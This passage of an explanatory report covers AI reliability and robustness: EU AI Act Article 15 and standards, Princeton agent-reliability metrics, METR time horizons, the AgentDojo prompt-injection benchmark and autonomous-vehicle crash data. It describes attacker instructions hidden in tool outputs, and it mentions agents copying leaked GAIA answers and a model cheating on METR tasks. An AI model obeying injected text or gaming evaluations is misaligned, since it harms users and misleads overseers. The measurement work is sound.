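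TS 5723 has the opposite weakness, because a system that works on two different days has arguably maintained its performance under "a variety of circumstances". The TAID Working Group's phrase "as intended by their developers" gives developers more to specify, but lets them set the level of performance themselves.

A vocabulary has to define a concept in one line and can leave the conditions to other documents. This causes trouble when somebody copies the line into a contract as a requirement. The council could keep the ISO wording as a heading, as long as it lists the circumstances and the permitted drop in performance underneath. The TAID Working Group takes a step in this direction by also defining "model correctness", an entry taken from a draft aviation standard. This definition covers normal conditions within a stated operational design domain, meaning the surroundings a system is designed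 for.

### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 applies to high-risk AI systems. These include safety components of certain regulated products, and systems for listed uses in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. It would apply to the council's sorter if the council were in the EU and the sorter counted as high-risk.

The provider would have to design the sorter to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently on all three throughout its life. Under paragraph 3, the instructions for use must declare the level of accuracy and the relevant metrics. Under paragraph 4, the sorter must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies inside the system or around it, and the provider must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this. The paragraph mentions backup and fail-safe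 plans as a way to achieve robustness, and one such plan would be to go back to reading messages by hand.

Paragraph 4 also covers systems that continue to learn after release. If the sorter trained on its own past labels, it would learn from thousands of examples that mould is routine. The provider must eliminate or reduce the risk of such feedback loops as far as possible.

Paragraph 5 covers attackers who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider's defences must address poisoned training data, poisoned components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. The resident with the pothole is presumably an "unauthorised third party", since he may write to the council but may not instruct its software. It is less clear whether a contractor with a valid staff login is one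 too. A provider that defended the sorter only against outsiders could therefore argue that it had met the wording, even though the contractor can do far more damage.

The article contains no minimum score, no test and no definition of robustness. It doesn't mention reliability by name, although the duties to perform consistently and to withstand faults cover part of it. It leaves the choice of metric open. Version B of the sorter was 97% accurate but found only 14 of 20 urgent messages, a recall of 70%. Its supplier could declare the accuracy and leave out the recall, unless an authority insisted that recall was a relevant metric.

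Tamponi and colleagues criticise these provisions as vague because they set general objectives without parameters, metrics or thresholds. Paragraph 2 supports their point, since under it the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which would be unnecessary if accepted ones existed. But their summary gives paragraph 3 as the duty to be resilient and omits the duty to declare accuracy, which is the easiest part of the article for an inspector to check. Article 13 also reduces the vagueness somewhat by requiring the instructions to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that users can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. A provider who did this thoroughly would be describing an operating envelope.

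### A general law and particular tests

Legislators have good reasons for leaving the numbers out. The Act applies to medical devices, exam marking and border control, and an appropriate error rate for one would be absurd for another. Suppliers may also aim only to meet the number in a statute. If the Act required 95% accuracy, a program that labelled all 400 of the council's messages routine would comply. Methods also become outdated quickly. Tamponi and colleagues themselves cite research suggesting that benchmarks can become obsolete within months, and the EU needed an amending regulation just to move the Act's deadlines.

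The EU therefore leaves the detail to standards, but there is disagreement over how much detail they should contain. Tamponi and colleagues report that in 2024 the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, argued for a small number of "horizontal" standards, which apply across sectors, with sector-specific provisions only where strictly necessary. It also wanted the horizontal requirements to be clear and prescriptive enough for particular uses. Tamponi and colleagues think it is hardly feasible to do both. They favour the approach in the Commission's formal request to the standards bodies, which allows specifications for particular uses and expects at least a range of technical options, with guidance on choosing among them.

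By their account, the planned robustness standards fall short of that request. Existing work deals almost entirely with neural networks and treats them as a uniform group. They had some hope for a third part of the ISO/IEC 24029 series, which they expected to cover both attacks and distribution shift, but doubted that one document could serve every context. *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3* (2026), a catalogue entry from the German standards body DIN, gives that part's February 2026 draft the narrower-sounding subtitle "Methodology for the use of statistical methods".

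Their own proposal has several layers. Horizontal standards would set shared principles and terms. Standards for each domain would list the perturbations that matter there, with their causes and remedies, organised by use, data and type of model. The European standards bodies would maintain a repository of recommended tests and benchmarks, to which providers could add methods and experiences. The repository would also point to suitable regulatory sandboxes, where companies test systems under an authority's supervision. In the council's case, the horizontal standards would require its supplier to state what must stay stable and against which changes. A standard for public services might then list typos, machine translation and surges of similar messages, and the repository would suggest ways to test each.

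This would help a small supplier that has never designed a robustness test. It would also take a great deal of work from committees that have already missed deadlines for the general standards. A supplier that sells the same language model to councils, hospitals and banks could face three sets of rules. Tamponi and colleagues ask for an exhaustive list of perturbations in each domain, but accept that identifying every possible risk is unrealistic. Additions to the repository would be informative only, so following them would give a provider no legal protection.

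An easier first step would be for the horizontal standard to list what a robustness claim must include and leave the details to the provider. Every provider would have to name a measure, the changes tested, their range and the largest acceptable drop in the measure, and explain why these suit the system's purpose. An inspector who knew nothing about council housing could then reject a claim with a missing part. The inspector would still need expert help to judge whether three swapped letters was a sensible limit, and standards for particular domains would be most useful for such judgments.

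### European standards in December 2026

A harmonised standard has more legal force than an ISO document because it carries a presumption of compliance, which the European Commission says shifts the burden of proof to the authorities. The Commission prefers to build on international standards but has found that some don't fit the Act. For example, it asked for a new quality management standard because the existing ISO/IEC one has different goals and definitions from the Act.

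Tamponi and colleagues describe TR 24029-1 as a harmonised standard on robustness, but Genorma's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1:2023* (2023) lists the European version as a technical report. The report gives background on methods, and following it does not create a presumption of compliance.

The Commission made its request in May 2023 to CEN and CENELEC, the two European bodies responsible. Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity are separate items among the ten areas it covers, while reliability is not on the list. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a later one of August 2025. By December 2026, the documents closest to the four objectives had reached these stages ("pr" marks a draft or planned standard):

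| Document | Subject | State |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published and cited in the Official Journal |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft, sent out for comment in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft, sent out for comment in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | In development |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project begun in August 2026 |

EN 18286 is the only harmonised standard for the Act so far. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (Ingenieros.es, 2026) reported that the Commission announced its citation on 19 October 2026. The standard covers how a provider organises its work, so no harmonised standard yet specifies how to measure the sorter's recall or which typos to test it with.

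Catalogues have disagreed about which part of the AI trustworthiness framework covers accuracy and robustness. The committee first planned a single framework that would also cover logging, transparency and human oversight, according to StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, a call for experts. It later divided the framework into parts. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is still titled "Part 2: Accuracy and robustness", but its summary is entirely about transparency. The title looks outdated, because the Luxembourg data sheet lists Part 2 as transparency and Part 3 as human oversight. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists accuracy as Part 4, and the newest entry, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, lists robustness as Part 5, with a start date of 4 August 2026.

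The cybersecurity draft is further along, and its opening pages are included in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*. Providers would identify the assets, vulnerabilities and threats that matter for their system, choose measures, and test them against stated assumptions about what an attacker knows, which is close to a threat model. The draft has separate clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling each kind of attack. It excludes conventional IT security, so a stolen staff password would largely be a matter for other standards. Where a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider may use another if it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. The draft states that it offers no guarantee against all possible attacks, which is more realistic than "any circumstances".

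Their definition of cybersecurity describes a set of activities, whereas Article 15 requires a property of the system, and a provider can carry out many activities without making a system secure. The definition also refers to "malicious" third parties, a word from the Act's preamble, while Article 15 itself uses "unauthorised". A man who only wants his street mended may well be unauthorised without being malicious.

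Providers may have another way to comply with the cybersecurity rules. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), the July 2026 law that amended the AI Act, a high-risk system that meets the requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, as far as the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them.

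The same regulation postponed the high-risk rules, and its preamble cites the delay in standards as one reason. The rules had been due to apply generally from 2 August 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as employment and essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in regulated products. The preamble also calls for further standards for companies that must comply with both the AI Act and product law, a modest step towards the sector-specific layer that Tamponi and colleagues want.

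Even the new dates leave little time. The logging draft went out for comment on 28 May 2026 and is scheduled for publication on 30 May 2027. If the robustness part also takes a year, it would have to go out for comment by early December 2026 to be published before the first rules apply. The Commission would then still have to review it before citing it.

CEN and CENELEC announced a temporary measure in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that lets draft AI standards skip the final formal vote if the earlier round of comment and voting goes well. The committee then deals with any comments in the next edition. Providers get the standard sooner, but the first edition may contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

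Outsiders have had difficulty following the standards. Copyright restricts access to the finished texts, and Tamponi and colleagues note that researchers often use other definitions as a result. On 27 November 2026, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness about how the standards bodies develop them (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). According to StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, a planned technical report will explain how the European standards fit together and give an overview of key terms. The report could help a provider notice that two standards use "robustness" differently, but it will contain no requirements, so it could not oblige either committee to change its wording.

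## Experiments that measure reliability, robustness and security

No harmonised European standard yet specifies how to test an AI system for robustness, so researchers have designed their own experiments. One of the most thorough for agents is in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Stephan Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University. They looked at how industries such as aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing judge whether a system is dependable, and found four recurring concerns: consistency, robustness, safety and predictability (whether a system can recognise when it is likely to fail).

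Rabanser and colleagues treat all four as dimensions of reliability, so they use the word more broadly than engineers who mean the probability of failure-free operation. By "safety" they mean the severity of operational mistakes, which is narrower than most definitions, and they do not study deliberate attacks.

### Twelve metrics

Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
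|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Action mix | Whether the runs use the same kinds of action in the same proportions |
| Consistency | Action order | Whether the runs take their actions in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | How steady cost, time and similar quantities are between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by ordinary accuracy |
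| Robustness | Environment | The same ratio when data formats and tool names change |
| Robustness | Prompt | The same ratio when the request is in different words |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | How often a success has higher confidence than a failure |
| Predictability | Brier score | How close confidence is to the result, task by task |
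| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks on which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm | How mild the violations are when they occur |

The formula for outcome consistency is

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the fraction of a task's runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if all its runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if exactly half succeed.

Two hypothetical agents attempt the same ten tasks many times. Agent A always solves the same eight and fails the other two. Agent B has an 80% chance of solving each task on each attempt.

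| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| At least one success in five runs of a random task | 80% | 99.97% |
| Five successes in five runs of a random task | 80% | 33% |

Evaluators call the last two quantities pass@5 and pass^5. Agent B is better for a programmer who can run five attempts through automatic checks and keep one that works. Agent A is safer for unattended work because its owner can identify the two tasks it fails and give them to someone else.

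Outcome consistency means little without accuracy beside it, because an agent that fails every task every time also scores 1. Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, was right only 20.5% of the time on a set of customer-service tasks but scored 0.76 for outcome consistency, according to Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku*, a page of test results.

Accuracy also limits how inconsistent an agent can be. Agent B's score of 0.36 is the lowest possible at 80% accuracy. The minimum is zero at 50% and 0.81 at 95%, so the scores of very accurate agents can't differ much.

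The score also depends on the number of runs. With five runs per task, agent B would score about 0.49 on average instead of 0.36, because a handful of runs often agree by chance. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's results page, describes a worse fault in an early version of the formula. That version gave zero to every task whose runs did not all agree, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five scored no better than one that succeeded three times. Outcome-consistency scores from the preprint are therefore not comparable with those in the final paper.

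The robustness metrics are ratios of the kind that Lassiter and Bent list, capped at 1. For predictability, the agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing each task. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings can't help anyone pick out the failures. The Brier score takes both calibration and discrimination into account:

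predictability = 1 − average of (c − y)²

Here c is the confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Rabanser and colleagues use this as the score for the whole predictability dimension. The score partly depends on accuracy, although they intended their metrics to be independent of it. An agent that always reports 100% confidence gets a score equal to its accuracy, so if it improves at the tasks, its predictability score rises even if it learns nothing about its own limits.

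### Why safety stays out of the average

The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety has its own score:

safety = 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of violations)

A violation has a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that behaves well on 99 tasks and deletes a customer's records on the hundredth scores 0.99 on safety. If it scored 0.80 on each of the other three dimensions, including safety would raise its average to 0.85. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the average for this reason, and want buyers to treat it as a hard constraint.

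Reporting rule violations separately from overall reliability helps only if someone checks the violation rate and sets a limit on it. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule on 64% of the customer-service tasks, yet its overall reliability was 0.70. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adopts many of the same metrics but rejects a composite score, and calls for setting a minimum result for each metric before testing starts. That seems better for buyers, since strength on one metric then can't make up for a dangerous weakness on another.

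### How the tests worked

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used the 165 questions in the validation set of the GAIA benchmark, which require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. They also used the airline tasks from tau-bench, in which an agent deals with a simulated customer and succeeds if the booking database ends up in the right state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team kept only the 26 verified ones.

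Each agent attempted every task five times. The team set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks words, to zero for every model that allowed it. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding errors and server load.

The team tested robustness to wording by having GPT-4o rewrite each request five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. For the environment tests, the team made changes such as turning "14:00:00" into "2:00 PM" and renaming the field "flight_number" to "flightNumber". In the fault tests, each tool call had a 20% chance of triggering a fault such as a timeout.

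The fault test was milder than its 20% fault rate suggests, because the testing software retries faulty calls before the agent sees a failure. In the published pseudocode, it retries up to three times, with successive recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. Only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) therefore reach the agent as failures.

### What the tests found

Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on tau-bench and barely noticeable ones on GAIA. Averaged over both benchmarks, agents on Princeton University's tracker range from 16.7% to 80.0% in accuracy but only from 0.69 to 0.87 in overall reliability, and the most accurate agent ranks third in reliability.

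Part of the contrast comes from the scales. Robustness makes up a third of the reliability average, and it had little room to rise because all 15 agents scored at least 0.84. Predictability ranged from 0.43 to 0.84, and consistency only from 0.69 to 0.84. The claim that reliability has lagged is therefore most convincing for consistency.

Agents tended to take the same kinds of action on every run, but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task. Consistency depended heavily on the benchmark. Princeton University's results page for GPT-5.5, *Agent*, lists consistency scores of 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other.

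Calibration improved clearly in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination improved on tau-bench but not on GAIA. The most accurate agent on the tracker averaged 0.54 on discrimination, where guessing would score 0.5. A user of such an agent may know roughly how often it fails but has almost no warning of which tasks it will fail.

Most agents coped well with tool faults and changed formats. Rewording the request caused more problems, and the six most reliable agents had prompt scores between 0.84 and 0.95. The drops were larger on GAIA, where a slight misreading can lead an agent to run a different web search. An airline agent has only a few valid actions, so a misreading has less effect.

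The newest models broke fewer rules. Their most common violation, as for the older models, was getting a refund or a charge wrong.

Small differences in tau-bench scores are weak evidence, because each of the 26 tasks accounts for almost four percentage points. The team also found that agents could get GAIA's answers from a file that came with the task or from copies on the web, and blocked both routes for the final version. Such a leak can inflate consistency as well as accuracy, because an agent that copies the answer gets it right every time.

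### Tests on other agents and newer models

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applied four of the metrics to agents using five OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The agents had to rerun the code behind published scientific papers. Several researchers worked on both studies, so this is not an independent replication. The more accurate agents were also more consistent, though the average success rate of 93% is high enough that outcome consistency can't fall below 0.74.

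The agents succeeded in 93% of runs but reported an average confidence of only 32%. Their confidence fell when commands failed, although failed commands were unrelated to whether the run succeeded. None of the five agents distinguished its successes from its failures better than chance. The Princeton team had found severe overconfidence on tau-bench, so a calibration score from one kind of task is evidently a poor guide to calibration on another.

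Other researchers have found the same instability between runs. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that an agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% on all ten. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a rerun of 50 tasks on newer models, in which results changed on 18% of tasks for GPT-Sol and 46% for Sonnet. Tasks that an agent had originally passed tended to score lower on the rerun, and tasks it had failed tended to score higher. These changes almost cancelled out in the average, so an overall score would not have shown them.

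*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that rewording a question can flip individual answers while average accuracy stays stable. The Princeton prompt metric can miss these changes because it compares averages. If new wording makes a model fail ten tasks it previously passed and pass ten it previously failed, the ratio is still 1.

Counting flipped answers can overstate the effect of a wording change, because some answers would flip even if the wording stayed the same. Agent B, which solves each task 80% of the time, would give different results on 32% of tasks if someone ran each task twice with the same prompt. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) therefore measures the two effects separately, as "sampling stability" when the prompt stays the same and "perturbation stability" when irrelevant details change.

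*Claw-Eval* (2026) used much harsher faults than the Princeton team, with up to 60% of calls to outside services returning an error or stalling for a few seconds. The share of tasks that three models solved at least once in three attempts barely changed, but the share they solved all three times fell sharply. Claude Opus 4.6 held up best and still solved 56.5% of tasks all three times at the highest fault rate. The near-perfect fault scores from Princeton are good evidence that agents can handle an occasional glitch, but weak evidence about how they handle frequent network faults.

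### Objections

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability is worth measuring separately from accuracy, because agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and two agents with equal accuracy can differ greatly in reliability, as agents A and B do at 80%. They accept that measuring reliability would be redundant if accuracy were perfect, since an agent that never made a mistake would also be consistent and could always be confident. Measuring it also adds less information as accuracy approaches 100%, because little room for inconsistency remains, but developers then usually move on to harder tasks.

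A second complaint is that variation can be useful. A brainstorming tool that offers the same ideas every time is consistent but not much help, and an agent that tries different routes may get past an obstacle that stops a more rigid agent. The Princeton reply is that users can drop or reweight any metric that doesn't suit their purpose. This is sensible, but overall scores with different weights can't be compared.

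Rabanser and colleagues used only one scaffold, or harness of software around the model, for each benchmark, and they acknowledge that another could produce a different reliability profile. In tests by Nadgir and colleagues, GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the tasks in one scaffold and 51.3% in another. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 82.1% in each of two scaffolds, but the results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. A reliability score therefore applies to a particular combination of model and scaffold.

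The safety scores depend on GPT-4o, a language model that read the agents' logs and rated each violation. It is older than most of the agents it assessed. Rabanser and colleagues concede that this judge has reliability problems and plan to develop human-validated measures. Until then, the decline in violations among newer models is more trustworthy than any exact rate.

Rabanser and colleagues agree that their metrics don't measure reliability in the classical engineering sense, and describe them as "a working operationalization, not a redefinition". They argue that researchers can start measuring before the theory is ready, as they did in software engineering, where people counted defects long before they had good models of reliability growth.

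The reply is fair as long as readers don't mistake the scores for probabilities. An overall reliability of 0.87 doesn't mean an 87% chance that some event will happen. The list of dimensions isn't settled either, as Pan and colleagues add recoverability and governability.

### Raising the required success rate

METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, measures the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete. It times skilled people on tasks, most of them in software, and then fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the 50% time horizon is the task length at which the agent's chance of success on the curve is 50%. The 80% horizon is the length at which that chance is 80%.

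Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both figures from METR's data file, as it stood in October 2026, for models released up to April 2026:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
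| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

Requiring 80% success instead of 50% shortens the horizon by a factor of between four and ten. It can also change how models rank. Claude Opus 4.6 has nearly twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon, although the uncertainty is wide enough that either could be ahead at 80%.

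METR finds that the two horizons grow at very similar rates. Metavert gives a doubling time of about 129 days. If both horizons keep to that pace, leading models in about nine to fourteen months will have an 80% success rate on tasks that today's leading models complete half the time.

This need not contradict the Princeton finding that reliability has barely improved, because the two groups measure different things. METR's 80% horizon rises whenever agents succeed more often at tasks of a given length, so people who keep giving agents the same work should see fewer failures each year. The Princeton metrics are designed to remove the effect of accuracy and measure what is left, such as whether the remaining failures fall on the same tasks each time.

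METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extending the existing curves would put the 99% horizon at about 20 seconds for Claude Opus 4.6 and three minutes for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but this tenfold difference depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve, so these estimates are no substitute for measurement.

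An 80% horizon also doesn't mean an 80% chance of success on every attempt. GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and gives mixed results on the rest. GPT-5 therefore behaves partly like agent A and partly like agent B.

The figures also depend on what counts as a success. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of METR's tasks. Metavert reports a 50% horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR excludes those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

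### Measuring resistance to attack

AgentDojo, a benchmark that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, tests agents against prompt injection. It gives an agent ordinary jobs, such as answering email or paying a bill, and hides an attacker's instructions in the data that its tools return. It has three main measures:

- Utility is the share of jobs that the agent completes when nobody attacks.
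- Utility under attack is the share that it completes, without side effects the attacker wanted, when the injected text is present.
- Attack success rate is the share of attacks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

Suppose the council tests an agent that books repairs on 100 jobs. It completes 80 without an attack. When every job contains an injected instruction, it completes 60 properly, obeys the attacker in 15, and does neither in 25. Its utility is 80%, its utility under attack is 60%, and the attack success rate is 15%. The attack success rate alone doesn't show that the agent completed 20 fewer jobs under attack, which would be a success for an attacker who only wanted to disrupt the service.

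The two utility measures also show when an agent resists attacks only because it does nothing. A weak agent may also have a low attack success rate, because it isn't capable enough to carry out the attacker's instructions.

Testers also need the run without an attack as a baseline. *RFC AI Agent Security*, Princeton University's response to a request for information, warns that agents behave inconsistently and cause harm "even without adversaries". If the council's agent sometimes books the wrong repair when no one is attacking it, testers shouldn't attribute every wrong booking during an attack to the attacker.

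Testing each attack several times gives more information than testing it once, because an attacker who can retry needs only one success. Suppose 100 attacks succeed 10% of the time on average. If ten of them always work and the other 90 never do, retrying doesn't help the attacker, and the council has ten specific vulnerabilities to fix. If each attack instead has a random 10% chance of working on each try, about 65 of the 100 will have succeeded at least once after ten tries. An agent that usually, but not always, refuses each attack is therefore much less secure than its average suggests.

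## What records of deployed systems show

Records of deployed systems can show how often a system fails on its real mix of work and whether a repair made failures rarer. A benchmark can't show either, because researchers choose its tasks in advance. Field records can also include events too rare to turn up in testing, such as a crash that happens once in a million miles.

To calculate a failure rate from such records, an assessor needs an agreed definition of failure, a count of exposure (in miles, hours of work or calls to software tools) and a log of changes to the system. These correspond roughly to the three parts of the reliability triangle. Pan and colleagues apply the idea to three cases, only one of which uses records from public roads.

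### Disengagements in California

Companies that test self-driving cars in California must report disengagements, which occur when a car leaves autonomous mode. According to *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021), a disengagement can be started by a warning from the car or by the test driver's judgement. Most disengagements are not crashes. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements that four companies reported between December 2017 and November 2019. The last column below gives 95% ranges calculated from their standard errors.

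| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2% | −5% to +1% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7% | −9% to −5% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −14% | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +1% | −4% to +5% |

Waymo had by far the most disengagements but the fewest per mile. Its cars drove about 2.7 million miles in the two years, while Zoox's drove fewer than 100,000 and disengaged seven times as often per mile.

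The model behind the table takes mileage into account directly. For each company, it assumes that

expected disengagements in month t = miles driven in month t × e^(α + βt)

Here α sets the starting rate of disengagements per mile, and β sets the monthly trend. If β is negative, the rate is falling, which engineers call reliability growth. A company that drives twice as many miles at the same rate should expect twice as many disengagements, so that increase doesn't indicate lower reliability.

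The simplest version of the model, called a Poisson model, also assumes that disengagements occur independently. The variance of the monthly count should then equal its expected value. Waymo averaged about nine disengagements a month, which implies a standard deviation of about three, but the actual counts varied more. Pan and colleagues measured this extra variation with a ratio, φ, which is about 1 when the Poisson assumption holds. φ was 2.03 for Waymo and 2.99 for Pony AI, but only about 1.1 for Cruise and Zoox.

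One explanation for the excess is that disengagements come in bunches. If roadworks on a regular test route make six cars hand over control in a week, the record contains six events with one cause. Changes in the fleet or in the mix of routes would have a similar effect. The simple model then makes the result look more certain than it is, as it does with clusters of related test questions.

The correction is to multiply each standard error by the square root of φ. For Waymo, this raises the standard error of β from 0.011 to 0.016. Its downward trend was close to statistical significance before the correction and clearly not significant after it. The estimated change over 24 months is a 40% fall in the rate, with a range from a 72% fall to a 28% rise. Pan and colleagues conclude that the honest course for Waymo was to keep monitoring rather than report progress. The improvements at Cruise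 and Pony AI remain statistically significant after the correction.

The correction allows for the extra scatter without explaining it, and the analysis also pools all of a company's cars. The 2021 study modelled each vehicle separately, which required daily mileage. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) explains that this daily figure is the monthly total divided by the number of days. A car that did all its driving in one week would therefore appear to have driven the same distance every day.

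The definition of failure is a more serious weakness. A company that tells its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt will report more disengagements and may well have fewer accidents. If a car does something dangerous and the driver doesn't react, no disengagement is recorded. A falling rate could therefore mean that the cars are better or that drivers take over less readily, and we couldn't tell which from more mileage, although much more is now available. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) reports over 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, about twice what the four companies drove in the two years of the study.

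### Failures caused on purpose

The other two cases come from a laboratory and a simulator. In the laboratory, researchers attacked an image classifier with altered pictures at planned strengths, retrained it, and counted its mistakes throughout. The classifier's accuracy fell but could recover as it adapted. The researchers' model of defect discovery was more accurate when it included the strength and mix of the attacks.

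The simulator study may help to explain why failures bunch. Researchers injected errors into the parts of a simulated self-driving car that detect objects and work out the car's position. They modelled the error rate of each part as

error rate = the part's own baseline rate + the extra rate triggered by errors in other parts

This fitted the data better than models that treated the parts as independent. When one error triggers others, a log that records only totals will show a cluster of errors but not which error started it.

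In both studies, the researchers knew what had caused each injected failure, whereas nobody knows the cause of every failure in the California data. But the researchers also chose how often to inject failures, so their results can't be used to estimate the failure rate in ordinary use. Pan and colleagues want field logs detailed enough to fit the same models to AI agents, with entries for handoffs between agents, independent checks and repairs. They found no such log in the literature.

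### Waymo's injury crashes

Waymo reports that its taxis drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, a much longer record than its test cars had in 2019. By its own analysis, they had 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is about 180 crashes, where human drivers would have had more than 1,000. The gap is too large to be due to chance, so the main uncertainty is whether the two rates measure the same thing.

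Human drivers leave many crashes unreported, while Waymo must report even minor ones. Waymo therefore compares only the more serious kinds of crash, and it raises the human injury figure because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, read the official incident reports from 2021 to 2024 one at a time. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police. Of 372 incidents involving driverless Waymo cars, they found 64 that would or might have been reported. Over about 50 million miles, that is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers.

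Counting all 372 incidents would have put Waymo's rate at about 7.4 per million miles, 83% above the human figure. The narrower count is fairer because police records also leave out most of human drivers' minor crashes. Still, the same driving record can look much safer or much more dangerous than that of human drivers, depending on what counts as a crash.

Teoh and colleagues found an 81% reduction in injury crashes (0.28 against 1.49 per million miles), almost exactly Waymo's own figure. The underlying rates in the two analyses are quite different, however. Waymo's human benchmark is higher, partly because it includes unreported crashes and gives more weight to the areas where its taxis drive most. The two analyses agree less closely on individual cities. In San Francisco, Waymo's analysis gives a 90% reduction in injury crashes, while the IIHS rates imply 76%.

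Another complication is that 31 of the 64 cars had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo answers that crashes in which any airbag deployed were also 82% less frequent, and that its airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied. This is good reason to think that empty seats account for only a small part of the difference.

The record of system changes is the weakest of the three ingredients. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautions that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so today's cars may differ from those that drove many of the recorded miles. Waymo replies that safety researchers routinely pool versions, and that smaller groups of miles give less statistical power. Both points are sound. If a faulty release doubled the injury rate for 5 million miles, it would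 cause three or four extra injury crashes, and the overall reduction would still round to 82%. Waymo judges new releases by separate tests and a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety.

Outsiders can't make the same comparison for Waymo's competitors because, as IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out, companies have to report crashes but not miles. Cruise vehicles had 50 crashes that a person would probably have reported, and Zoox vehicles had ten, but outsiders can't tell whether either number is high without knowing the mileage.

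### Cars in closed lanes

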